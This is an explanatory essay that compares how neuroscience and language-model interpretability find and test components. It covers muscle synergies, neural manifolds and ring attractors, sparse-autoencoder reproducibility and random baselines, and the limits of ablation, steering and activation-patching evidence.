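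However, a finger is only loosely comparable to other limbs. When a model leg pushed, seven components were necessary for its 14 muscles, so mechanics would not explain a result with far fewer. Kutch and Valero-Cuevas accept this and recommend building a mechanical model for each experiment to predict how many components would appear without any neural grouping. They also used PCA rather than NMF, although the single-joint example suggests that NMF has the same problem.

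Bizzi and Cheung reply that in frogs, synergies persist after researchers cut the sensory nerves from the leg. Without those nerves, a muscle can't respond to its own stretch through the nervous system, so this is strong evidence that stretch responses don't fully explain synergies in frogs. They also note that walking and running involve only four or five synergies, fewer than the seven predicted from the leg's mechanics. This is weaker evidence because, as they admit, the figure of seven comes from a different task.

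Both sides cite the finding that stroke patients have similar synergies in their affected and unaffected arms. Bizzi and Cheung attribute it to spinal modules that survive damage to the cortex, while Kutch and Valero-Cuevas note that a patient's two arms have similar mechanics. The differences between the arms are more informative. In more severely impaired patients, more of the synergies in the affected arm looked like mergers of those in the unaffected arm. Mechanics alone doesn't easily explain this, since a stroke changes the nervous system much more than the arm's mechanics.

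### Moving tendons and virtual surgery

A more direct test is to change the mechanics and see whether the synergies change too. *Multi-timescale neural adaptation underlying long-term musculoskeletal reorganization* reports on two monkeys after tendon-transfer surgery changed how some of their muscles moved the fingers. NMF gave four synergies that explained over 80% of the variance in each monkey. The monkeys adapted by changing when these synergies were active rather than by breaking them up. This suggests that the mechanics had not determined the synergies, since the surgery should otherwise have changed them.

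Experiments can simulate moving a person's tendons without surgery. *Myoelectric control and virtual reality to enhance motor rehabilitation after stroke* describes how participants hold their arm still and move a cursor with their muscle activity. The software can then change the direction in which each muscle pushes the cursor.

Suppose a participant always activates muscles 1 and 2 together, which pushes the cursor right, and muscles 3 and 4 together, which pushes it up. The software could swap the two pairs, so that muscles 1 and 2 push up and muscles 3 and 4 push right. This "virtual surgery" is compatible with the synergies, since the participant only has to use each one in place of the other. Alternatively, the software could make muscle 2 push left. The first synergy then pushes the cursor equally left and right, so the cursor doesn't move. To move it right, the participant has to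 activate muscle 1 without muscle 2, which no combination of the two synergies can do.

*A modular architecture for trial-by-trial learning of redundant muscle activity patterns* notes that people adapt faster to compatible surgeries than to incompatible ones, which led to failures in learning. If synergies were only a convenient description, the two kinds of surgery should be about equally hard, provided that both require similar changes in muscle activity. The difference is probably the best evidence that synergies constrain control, because the researchers used NMF's components to predict the result of a new intervention. The source of the constraint is still unclear, since a lifetime of using muscles 1 and 2 together might make them hard to separate even if no module in the spinal cord links them.

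The dispute has narrowed but not ended. *Frequency-specific intermuscular coherence of synergistic muscles during an isometric force generation task* says that several approaches support a neural origin for synergies, but that the mechanisms at different levels are still unclear. *Toward Robust and Reliable Muscle Synergy Analysis*, a survey of methods, still calls modular control a long-standing hypothesis. There is good evidence that the nervous system favours certain combinations of muscles, but much weaker evidence that NMF's components in any particular data set are those combinations, since the number of components, the task and the mechanics of the limb all affect what NMF returns.

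### Activity patterns that monkeys struggle to leave

Neuroscientists have applied the logic of virtual surgery to the brain. In *Neural constraints on learning* (2014), Sadtler and colleagues trained monkeys to move a cursor through a brain-computer interface, using the activity of about 90 neural units in the motor cortex. Each unit was one neuron or a few close together. With this interface, the researchers knew exactly how neural activity affected the cursor.

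They first reduced the activity to ten dimensions with factor analysis, which resembles PCA but allows each recorded unit its own independent noise. The cursor's velocity depended only on the values along these ten dimensions. They then changed this rule in one of two ways. One change altered how the ten values moved the cursor, so the monkey could succeed with patterns of activity inside the usual ten-dimensional space. The other altered how the units contributed to the ten values, so the monkey needed patterns outside that space.

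For example, suppose two neurons usually rise and fall together, and the cursor moves right when their sum is high. Making it move left instead is a change of the first kind, because the monkey can still use the patterns it already produces. Making the cursor follow the difference between the two neurons is a change of the second kind, because to move it the monkey has to make one neuron rise while the other falls.

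Within a session, the monkeys learned changes of the first kind much better, even though the researchers had chosen both kinds to be about equally disruptive at first. So the ten-dimensional space predicted what the monkeys could easily learn, as well as summarising what they did in the original task. But Oby and colleagues found in 2019 that monkeys could learn to produce new patterns with several days of training.

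This is good evidence for the space but not for the individual components, because rotating the ten factors gives ten different components that span exactly the same space. The monkeys' performance would have been identical with either set. The result also concerns which patterns the motor cortex can produce, not which ones the rest of the brain reads, since only the researchers' own program read the activity in the experiment.

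In *Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*, Oby and colleagues (2025) asked whether the order of the patterns is also fixed. Monkeys moved a cursor back and forth between two targets. The researchers found a two-dimensional view of the neural activity in which the path from the first target to the second differed from the path back. They displayed the cursor in this view, so that the monkeys could see these paths and had a reason to change them, but the paths remained much the same. The monkeys couldn't follow their natural paths in reverse even when the task required it.

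In the dispute about rotations in the motor cortex, this result supports the view that the time course reflects how the network works. If the paths were only a product of smoothing or of the analysis, nothing would stop the monkeys from reversing them. But the result doesn't establish that the motor cortex generates the sequence by itself, since signals from other areas could impose a sequence that the monkeys also couldn't reverse.

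### The ring that tracks heading

The best evidence that a brain uses a low-dimensional quantity comes from neurons that track which way an animal is facing. *The intrinsic attractor manifold and population dynamics of a canonical cognitive circuit across waking and sleep* (Chaudhuri et al., 2019) analysed recordings of such neurons in mice. It searched for a curve in the activity without using any information about the animal's heading, and found a ring. The activity's position along the ring matched the direction of the head.

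The activity stayed on the ring during REM sleep, when the mouse wasn't turning its head and had no visual cues about its direction. This suggests that connections in the brain maintain the ring. Without the sleep recordings, the activity could have formed a ring simply because headings do, just as the activations in an earlier example lay on a curve because the inputs did. The recordings don't show that the mouse uses the ring.

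In fruit flies, the neurons that track heading form a ring, and a single bump of activity moves around it as the fly turns. Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Ring attractor dynamics in the Drosophila central brain*, used light to create a bump at a chosen place on the ring. The original bump disappeared, and the circuit maintained the new one. Green and colleagues (2019), in *A neural heading estimate is compared with an internal goal to guide navigation*, shifted the bump while flies were walking in a straight line. The flies turned in the direction that would return the bump to its earlier position.

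This shows that the circuit uses the bump's position in the full sense. The circuit maintains that position, and changing it changes the fly's behaviour as one would predict if the bump represented heading. But researchers didn't find the bump with a decomposition, because they already knew from the anatomy where to look. PCA would also be a poor way to find this variable, because it splits the ring across several components, none of which is the angle.

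### What one visual area passes to another

In all of these experiments, researchers found components from the activity of one population. Semedo and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical areas interact through a communication subspace*, used a second population to decide which directions mattered in the first. They recorded simultaneously from V1, the first visual area of the cortex, and V2, which receives much of its input from V1, while anaesthetised monkeys were shown moving stripes. They subtracted the average response to each stimulus so that the two areas wouldn't appear related merely because both responded to the same stripes.

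They then predicted the remaining activity in V2 from that in V1 with reduced-rank regression, which minimises

‖Y − XB‖², subject to rank(B) = r

Here X holds the activity in V1, Y holds the activity in V2, and B is the matrix of weights used to predict Y from X. Limiting the rank of B to r lets the prediction use only r directions in V1. In the example with a and b, the regression with r = 1 would return the diagonal exactly.

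Semedo and colleagues found that two or three directions in V1's activity predicted V2's activity about as well as all of V1's activity did. Predicting a second group of V1 neurons took more directions, so the small number didn't just reflect simple activity in V1. The directions that predicted V2 also differed from those along which V1 varied most, since it took more of V1's largest shared patterns to predict V2 equally well. Much of V1's activity could therefore vary without any detectable effect on V2.

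This is the same mismatch between variance and use as in the two-neuron example, but the evidence is correlational. If a third area sends the same signal to both V1 and V2, the regression will find a direction in V1 that predicts V2's activity even if V2 never reads it. V2 could also respond to other directions that hardly varied during the recording, or that affect only unrecorded V2 neurons. To show that V2 reads the directions the regression found, one would have to change V1's activity along them and see whether V2 responds more than it does to equally large changes along other directions.

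### Latent circuits

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, went a step further and looked for components together with the connections between them. Their model assumes that the recorded activity y reflects a much smaller circuit x:

y ≈ Qx

dx/dt = −x + f(Wx + Uu)

Each entry of x is a node that stands for one task variable. The columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that show where each node appears in the recorded activity. W holds the connections between the nodes, U feeds the inputs u into the nodes, and f is a simple nonlinear function. Unlike PCA or NMF, the method requires the nodes to produce the correct behaviour as well as describe the activity.

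Langdon and Engel fitted their model to artificial networks trained on a task in which a subject sees moving coloured dots, and a cue indicates whether to report the colour or the direction of movement. Earlier analyses had found that information about the irrelevant feature remained in the activity of the prefrontal cortex, which suggested that the brain doesn't filter it out before making the decision. Langdon and Engel found a different mechanism in the artificial networks, in which the nodes for the cue inhibit the nodes for the irrelevant feature.

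A small circuit that fits the activity could still be wrong about how the larger network works, so they tested it by changing the network's connections. Suppose the small circuit has a connection from node j to node i, whose directions in the full network are qⱼ and qᵢ. Strengthening that connection by δ corresponds to adding

δqᵢqⱼᵀ

to the full network's table of weights. The network then reads its own activity along qⱼ, multiplies the value by δ, and adds the result along qᵢ. This changes many weights at once, each by a small amount. The changes affected the network's choices in the way the small circuit predicted.

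This is stronger evidence than an effect on the output, which both PCA components had in the example with a and b. It tests how one component affects another, and a prediction about a specific connection is much less likely to be right by chance.

Langdon and Engel also fitted the model to recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys doing the same task, and found similar suppression of the irrelevant feature. But they tested the connections only in the artificial networks, so for the monkeys the circuit remains a hypothesis that fits the recordings and the behaviour. Testing it the same way would mean changing many connections between neurons in a precise pattern, which researchers can do easily in an artificial network but not in a monkey's brain.

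## Are the features found in language models reproducible, and better than random ones?

As with brains, nobody knows a language model's true variables. But researchers can train many SAEs on the same model and compare them with SAEs that had little chance to learn the right directions.

The early results looked promising. Korznikov and colleagues recount that researchers first found readable latents in small transformers, such as latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology. By 2024 they had scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, then leading models. Some conjectured that a large enough dictionary would contain a model's "true features". *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes the hope that a complete list of features would let people check safety properties, for example that a model will never lie.

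### What agreement between runs can establish

SAE training starts from random weights. If the data and the objective determine a single dictionary, and training finds it, every run should produce the same latents, apart from their order. If two runs produce different dictionaries, at most one can be the complete list of variables the model computes with. Nelson and colleagues therefore call agreement between runs a "bare minimum" for uncovering a model's true mechanism.

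However, a latent found in only one run may still correspond to a real feature. If a model has many more features than the SAE has latents, two runs could each find a different subset of the real features.

Agreement between runs doesn't show that the latents are right either, since every run could make the same mistake, such as learning one latent for "blue square" instead of separate latents for the colour and the shape.

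### Two runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the output of a middle layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. They trained both on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing of latents between the two SAEs with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the decoder directions and once with the encoder weights. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

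By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on a layer of the larger Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%.

These numbers are low but far above chance, so the two runs must have found some of the same structure. Two random directions in the 768 dimensions of this Pythia layer typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.04, and it would be practically impossible for even one random pair to reach 0.7.

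Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each other run, this figure would be about 1%. So there seems to be a core of latents that appear in most runs, and a large remainder that are absent from most. The most frequently active latents tended to be in the core, although many frequently active latents were not. The other latents could be real features from a pool so large that two runs rarely share them, or they could be arbitrary ways of fitting the part of the activations that the core doesn't reconstruct.

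An accurate description of a latent is not enough to show that the latent is reproducible. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent and scored how well the description predicted its activity. Latents that appeared in more runs had better descriptions on average, but many that appeared in only one run also scored well. For example, one latent was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The latent matched to it in the other SAE was active on fragments of words, and the two had a similarity of only 0.10.

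Agreement between runs also depends on how the SAEs are designed and trained. It fell when the SAEs had more latents or more of them active at once, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, even at the same sparsity. Earlier studies found that over 90% of latents were shared between runs on GPT-2, but they used smaller dictionaries and ReLU. Agreement alone isn't a good enough reason to choose a design, because TopK SAEs recovered the most features in the synthetic tests by Korznikov and colleagues, though those tests didn't include a plain ReLU SAE.

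### Different directions in the same plane

Some of the disagreement between runs may be harmless. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) proposes that unstable latents arise because every run finds the same subspace but picks different directions within it. It tests this on synthetic data in 32 dimensions, with 80 features spread through the space and 20 confined to a plane. The 80 features reappeared in almost every run, but those in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time.

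If 20 directions are spread evenly around a plane, neighbours are only 18 degrees apart, so rotating the whole set by a few degrees gives a different dictionary that fits almost as well. The same seems to happen on real activations. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding that unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in subspaces that recur across runs.

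On this account, an SAE resembles PCA in the example where PCA found the right plane but the wrong directions. That is better than finding noise, but a researcher who labels or changes a single latent still relies on an arbitrary choice of direction. A network may also use a whole plane, for instance to store the months in a circle, in which case no direction in that plane is more correct than the others.

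### Larger dictionaries

Changing the size of the dictionary also changes the latents. Early studies found that a latent for base64 (a way of encoding data as text) split into three in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. They also found that larger SAEs had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller one didn't represent at all.

Leask and colleagues measured both effects using eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. For each latent in a larger SAE, they found the most similar decoder direction in a smaller one. If the cosine similarity was below 0.7, they called the latent novel. This rule is more lenient than the one Paulo and Belrose used, because it ignores the encoder and lets several latents in the larger SAE match the same latent in the smaller one.

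Even so, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE had no counterpart in the smallest. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours had a similarity of only about 0.3. When Leask and colleagues added latents without a counterpart to the smaller SAE, reconstruction usually improved. Adding latents with a counterpart usually made it worse, because they duplicated information already in the SAE, so they had to replace the old latents instead. Using a threshold of 0.4, Leask and colleagues also found latents with and without counterparts in SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B.

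The novel latents show that the smaller SAEs were incomplete. A different problem is that some of the others resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". To investigate this, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 SAEs. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four to reconstruct each direction. For example, it decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into latents for scientists, famous people, German, space and words that start with E, among others.

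The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the directions. If the directions had been random, the best four from a random set of 2,304 would have explained only about 5%, so the latents of the larger SAE do have shared parts. The meta-SAE's latents were also similar to those of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size is likely to give a unique, complete list of indivisible features. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

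That is a reasonable conclusion about SAEs, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 has no "Einstein" variable. The model might well represent Einstein along his own direction, near the directions for scientists and Germans because he has much in common with them. The 45% of the variance that the meta-SAE missed could include whatever is specific to Einstein. To tell which description fits the network, we would need to know whether later layers respond to Einstein in particular or only to parts such as "scientist" and "German".

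### Making the runs agree

Nelson and colleagues tried to make SAEs more repeatable by allowing negative values, penalising overlapping directions and giving the encoder several steps. They trained SAEs with 4,096 latents, 40 of them active, on layer 12 of Pythia-160M. They paired the decoder directions with the Hungarian algorithm and averaged the pairs' cosine similarities without a threshold. They also checked whether paired latents were active on the same inputs. The last column of the table gives their overlap scores converted to an approximate number of latents.

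| SAE | Average cosine similarity between runs | Active latents in common, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 23 |
| With negative values | 0.87 | 31 |
| With negative values and overlap penalty | 0.86 | 28 |
| With all three changes | 0.80 | 22 |

Allowing negative values helped a lot, but adding the several-step encoder more than cancelled the gain. In a vision model, the overlap penalty increased agreement on which latents were active instead of reducing it, so the best remedy seems to depend on the network. Nelson and colleagues suspect that, besides difficulties in training, their dictionaries may have been too small.

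The first row also shows that similar dictionaries can describe the same input differently. With an ordinary TopK SAE, the paired directions were fairly similar, yet 17 of the 40 latents active in one run had no active partner in the other. A researcher who used the two SAEs to list the concepts Pythia represents in a sentence would get substantially different lists.

The four versions differed in agreement but had nearly the same standard scores. On sparse probing, which detects concepts from a few latents, all four scored between 0.906 and 0.909.

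Ghosh and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they varied the amount of training data. They trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. Their main examples were a BatchTopK SAE with about 16,000 latents and a ReLU SAE with about 65,000, both on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. With 25 million vectors, reconstruction and several other scores were close to the reference, and on some tests the smaller runs did better. The latents converged much more slowly. By the rule that Paulo and Belrose used, the BatchTopK SAE shared 2% of its latents with the reference at 5 million vectors, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. The ReLU SAE rose from 28% to 47% over the same range.

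The cosine threshold accounts for much of this. Even at 5 million vectors, pairing latents by encoder and pairing them by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents. But this agreement is weak evidence that the paired latents represent the same feature. In one pair from a ReLU SAE, the first latent was active on words about cancer and other medical topics, and its partner was active on mathematical expressions and code.

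Some of the matches may also arise because both SAEs started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latents have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the starting weights differed. If they were the same, runs with different starting weights would probably agree less. Paulo and Belrose warn of a similar problem with Gemma Scope, whose SAEs all started from the same random seed, so agreement between them may overstate how repeatable the latents are.

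### Language models with random weights

A score that measures whether an SAE has found what a model learned should be much lower for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used three kinds of random model. The first was the model before training. The second had every weight matrix replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and the third was like the second but kept the trained token embeddings. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token was given a different vector each time it occurred.

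They then trained TopK SAEs on each model and had a language model describe 100 latents per SAE. To score a description, they gave a language model texts with some tokens marked and asked it to use the description to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the latent. In the larger models, the SAEs on random models scored about as well as those on the trained model, while the control scored close to chance.

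The likely reason is that even a random network preserves the identity of its input. If the word "bank" always enters as the same vector, the activations it produces will resemble one another, so an SAE can learn a latent for "bank" that is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models tended to be active on one or a few tokens. In the trained model, latents became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A simple measure of how many tokens activate a latent therefore distinguished the trained model from the random ones, which the interpretability score did not.

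The gap in interpretability was clearer in the smallest models, perhaps because every dictionary was 64 times the size of its layer, so smaller models had fewer latents. Pythia-70M had about 33,000, fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, while Pythia-6.9B had about 262,000, enough for several per token.

Other tests have distinguished trained networks from random ones. Earlier work found a clear difference in interpretability scores for one-layer transformers, and SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess may be different because its useful concepts needn't be rare, unlike many concepts in language. They argue that a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found anything the model learned to compute. They don't claim that SAEs are wrong about random models. A latent for "bank" may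 describe a random network accurately, because the network does carry that information.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model but restricted what the SAE could learn. They compared ordinary SAEs with three baselines, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160.

- In the **frozen decoder**, the directions stay at their random starting values, but the encoder still learns when each latent should be active.
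- In the **frozen encoder**, the encoder weights stay random, so the SAE can learn only the activation thresholds and the directions.
- In the **soft-frozen decoder**, the directions start out random and can move, but training pulls back any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting value falls below 0.8.

They reported that the baselines nearly matched full training on explained variance (0.79 versus 0.85), interpretability (0.87 versus 0.90) and sparse probing (0.69 versus 0.72), and slightly exceeded it on causal editing (0.73 versus 0.72). Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact in the model's answers, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

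The comparison is weaker than it sounds because the probing score comes from the frozen-decoder baseline and the other three figures come from the soft-frozen one. The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
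| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No single baseline comes close to full training on every measure. The frozen encoder also did much worse on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. The frozen decoder in the table had some information about the data, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations.

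The soft-frozen decoder is also much less random than its name suggests. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, so a latent can become 0.8 times its starting direction plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction learned in training. Its cosine similarity with a feature can therefore rise from zero to 0.6. Among 73,728 purely random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the closest to a given feature would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09.

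Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has practically no chance of being within reach of any soft-frozen latent. This is correct, but it only rules out latents that point exactly at the feature. Many latents that each point partly towards the feature could still represent it well together. For example, if 100 latents each combine 0.6 of the same feature with 0.8 of an unrelated random direction, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the feature. This could explain why the soft-frozen SAE did so well on causal editing, which can change many latents at once.

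Korznikov and colleagues answer a similar objection by pointing out that researchers usually label and change latents one at a time, so an SAE whose latents are meaningful only in groups would be much less useful. They also note that the baselines stayed within about 8% of fully trained SAEs when the probe could use five latents. When they tightened the limit on movement from 0.8 to 0.95, which allows a turn of only 18 degrees, the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. This shows that a good score doesn't require accurate directions more convincingly than the headline result does.

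Some of the other matches are due more to how the score is calculated than to the SAEs. The causal editing score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that does nothing should get about 0.5. On Llama 3 8B, the fully trained SAE scored 0.53, so no baseline could have fallen far behind it. One frozen decoder scored 0.49 even though its explained variance was 0 and its probing results were at chance.

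Across all the models and layers tested, full training was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each comparison used only three runs, so a gap that wasn't significant could still be real.

### Bad tests and bad features

These results show that good scores on the usual metrics are little evidence that an SAE has found the right features, because SAEs with inaccurate directions, or trained on random models, can score nearly as well. The results don't show that SAEs find nothing, and Korznikov and colleagues describe them as a criticism of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each score.

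SAEs disagree between runs and fail on synthetic data, which is separate evidence that they recover features only partially. But the agreement that does exist between runs is evidence against the claim that SAEs find nothing, because the baselines would agree much less. Frozen decoders with different random directions would share no latents at all. Even if two soft-frozen latents both moved as far as they could towards the same feature, their final cosine similarity would be only about 0.36, because their starting directions would be nearly perpendicular. That is well below the 0.7 needed to count them as shared. By the same threshold, the fully trained SAEs in Paulo and Belrose's tests shared 30% to 42% of their latents.

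## Do interventions show that the network uses the components?

Components can give good reconstructions, have readable labels and recur across runs even if later layers don't use them. A more direct test is to change a component inside the running network and observe the output. Researchers mainly do this by ablation, steering or swapping, and success means something different for each method.

### Ablation, steering and swapping

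Ablation removes a component by fixing its value, usually at zero or at its average. If the output gets worse, the network depended on something the component carried. The result can depend on the replacement value. If a component's value is always between 9 and 11, fixing it at 10 removes only its information about the input. Fixing it at 0 also creates activations that never normally occur, which could damage the output for unrelated reasons.

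Steering adds a multiple of the component's direction to the activations. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its usual maximum in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Later layers therefore respond to this direction in a way that fits its label, but the experiment doesn't show what the direction does at ordinary strengths.

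Swapping, also called activation patching or an interchange intervention, copies a component's value from one input to another. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". A researcher records the component's value on this sentence, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with the recorded value in place of the usual one. If the model now answers "Paris", the component seems to carry the landmark's location. For a direction v of length 1, swapping from input A into input B gives the activation vector

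h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

A swap is more demanding than steering because the component has to differ between the two inputs as well as affect the output. It can also test a specific hypothesis about the computation. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a model that may add 17 and 25 by carrying a 1 from the units to the tens. If a component holds the carry, copying its value from 30 + 47, which needs no carry, into 17 + 25 should make the model answer 32 instead of 42. Getting this predicted error would be much better evidence for the hypothesis than just getting a worse answer.

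### Directions that are only roughly right

An intervention can work well even if the direction is wrong. In the x² layer, the second PCA component was 37 degrees away from the direction the next layer reads, yet pushing the activations along it had about 80% of the full effect.

Swapping a component's value between two inputs is not a much stricter test, because it can succeed even when the component only roughly matches the variable's direction. Suppose a network stores a variable along one direction, and a component has a cosine similarity of c with it. If two inputs differ only in this variable, by an amount Δ, their values along the component differ by cΔ. Moving the activations by cΔ along the component then changes the variable by c²Δ. With c = 0.8, the swap transfers 64% of the difference. If the network's answer depends only on whether the variable is above or below the midpoint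 between the two inputs' values, a swap along any direction less than 45 degrees from the true one changes the answer every time, because it transfers more than half the difference.

Because of this inaccuracy, the same swap with c = 0.8 also moves the activations by 0.48Δ at right angles to the true direction, which may change other variables. A researcher who checks only the intended effect would miss any such changes.

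### A swap that activates a dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues show that a swap can succeed even along a direction that plays no part in the network's normal computation. In a small version of their example, a network receives a number x and returns it unchanged through a connection that bypasses a layer of two neurons. The first neuron also holds x but doesn't affect the output. The second is always 0, but if it were not, twice its value would be added to the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first neuron's direction causally disconnected and the second's dormant.

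The layer's activations are (1, 0) when x = 1 and (5, 0) when x = 5. Their values along the diagonal (0.71, 0.71) are 0.71 and 3.54, a difference of 2.83. Replacing the first input's diagonal value with the second's therefore adds 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71) = (2, 2) to the first input's activations, which gives (3, 2). The output is then 1 from the bypass plus 2 × 2 from the second neuron, or 5, as we would expect if the diagonal carried x.

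| Part swapped from x = 5 into x = 1 | New activations | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (5, 0) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Both neurons | (5, 0) | 1 |
| Diagonal | (3, 2) | 5 |

Swapping the diagonal's value changes the output because the first neuron differs between the inputs and the second affects the output. Swapping either neuron alone has no effect, and neither does swapping the whole layer. The diagonal swap produces the activations (3, 2), which never occur on a real input, even though the diagonal's value was copied from one.

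The other interventions wouldn't reveal the problem either. If x is 0 on average, ablating the diagonal turns (x, 0) into (x/2, −x/2), so the output becomes x − x = 0 for every input, and the ablation appears to remove the variable completely. Steering along the diagonal also changes the output in the expected direction. All three methods indicate that the diagonal carries x, even though the network never uses the diagonal to compute its output.

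Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary", the indirect object. Earlier research had found attention heads that signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later heads that use this signal to copy the other name. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for the direction that carries the signal. DAS trains a direction so that swapping its value changes the output as intended. They swapped the value between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, which was supposed to make the model give the wrong name.

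They trained one direction in the residual stream, the running total that each layer takes as input and adds its output to. They trained another in an MLP layer, a block of neurons that also adds to this total. This particular MLP layer seemed to have almost no role in the task.

| Part swapped | Reduction in the preference for the correct name | Preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
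| Direction in the MLP layer | 47% | 4% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 14% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 124% | 55% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 141% | 75% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 128% | 63% |

A reduction above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average. In the MLP layer, the direction had a substantial effect even though swapping the whole layer slightly increased the preference for the correct name. Removing the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero eliminated most of this effect. The direction in the residual stream passed both checks, and only the heads already known to send the position signal wrote different values along it for the two name orders. This is good evidence that GPT-2 uses that direction.

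They also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random ones when computing the effect of the swap. They could still train a direction that worked, even better than the original one. A successful swap in this layer is therefore weak evidence of what the layer has learned.

Makelov and colleagues expect the problem to be common. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space don't affect the layer's output. Some of these will still correlate with any variable that the residual stream carries past the layer. Other patterns of neurons could write almost anything to the residual stream, even if they never do so on real inputs. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream instead, because a variable can't bypass it.

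The problem also appeared in GPT-2 XL, with directions that changed which fact the model recalled. Each swap along these directions was equivalent to a small edit of the layer's weights. This may explain why researchers can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

### Is the dormant pathway an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Geiger is also an author of the 2024 version of the original paper. The reply argues that such directions simply reflect how a network represents information across many neurons. Nothing prevents inputs from producing variation along directions that later layers ignore, so a good component may lie partly along them.

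Their best argument uses the full version of the toy network, in which the bypass is a third neuron in the same layer. The activations are then (x, 0, x), and the output adds twice the second neuron to the third. The third neuron carries x. But if we remove the part of its direction that has no effect on the output, (0, 0, 1) becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along what remains transfers only 20% of the difference, so the test for an illusion wrongly rejects the direction that carries x.

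The swap transfers 20% because the remaining part is left shorter than length 1. If we rescale it to length 1, the swap transfers everything. But rescaling also raises the transfer for the misleading diagonal from 40% to 100%, so the test accepts that direction too. In this network, the test can't separate the two directions with or without rescaling.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), the longer version of the original paper, accepts that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because rotating the layer's axes can swap the two directions. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix the neurons of an MLP layer with the residual stream that bypasses it. The dispute therefore partly depends on whether the neurons and the residual stream should count as separate. Researchers who want to know what one MLP layer contributes have to treat them as separate, and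 for them the result with random weights is a serious warning.

Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. They consider a 4% success rate a failure to find anything, because GPT-2 solves about 92% of the examples. They point out that the preference measure can fall by about half without changing an answer, for instance if the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues argue that we should not expect one part of the network to change many answers, because four heads write the position signal and three read it.

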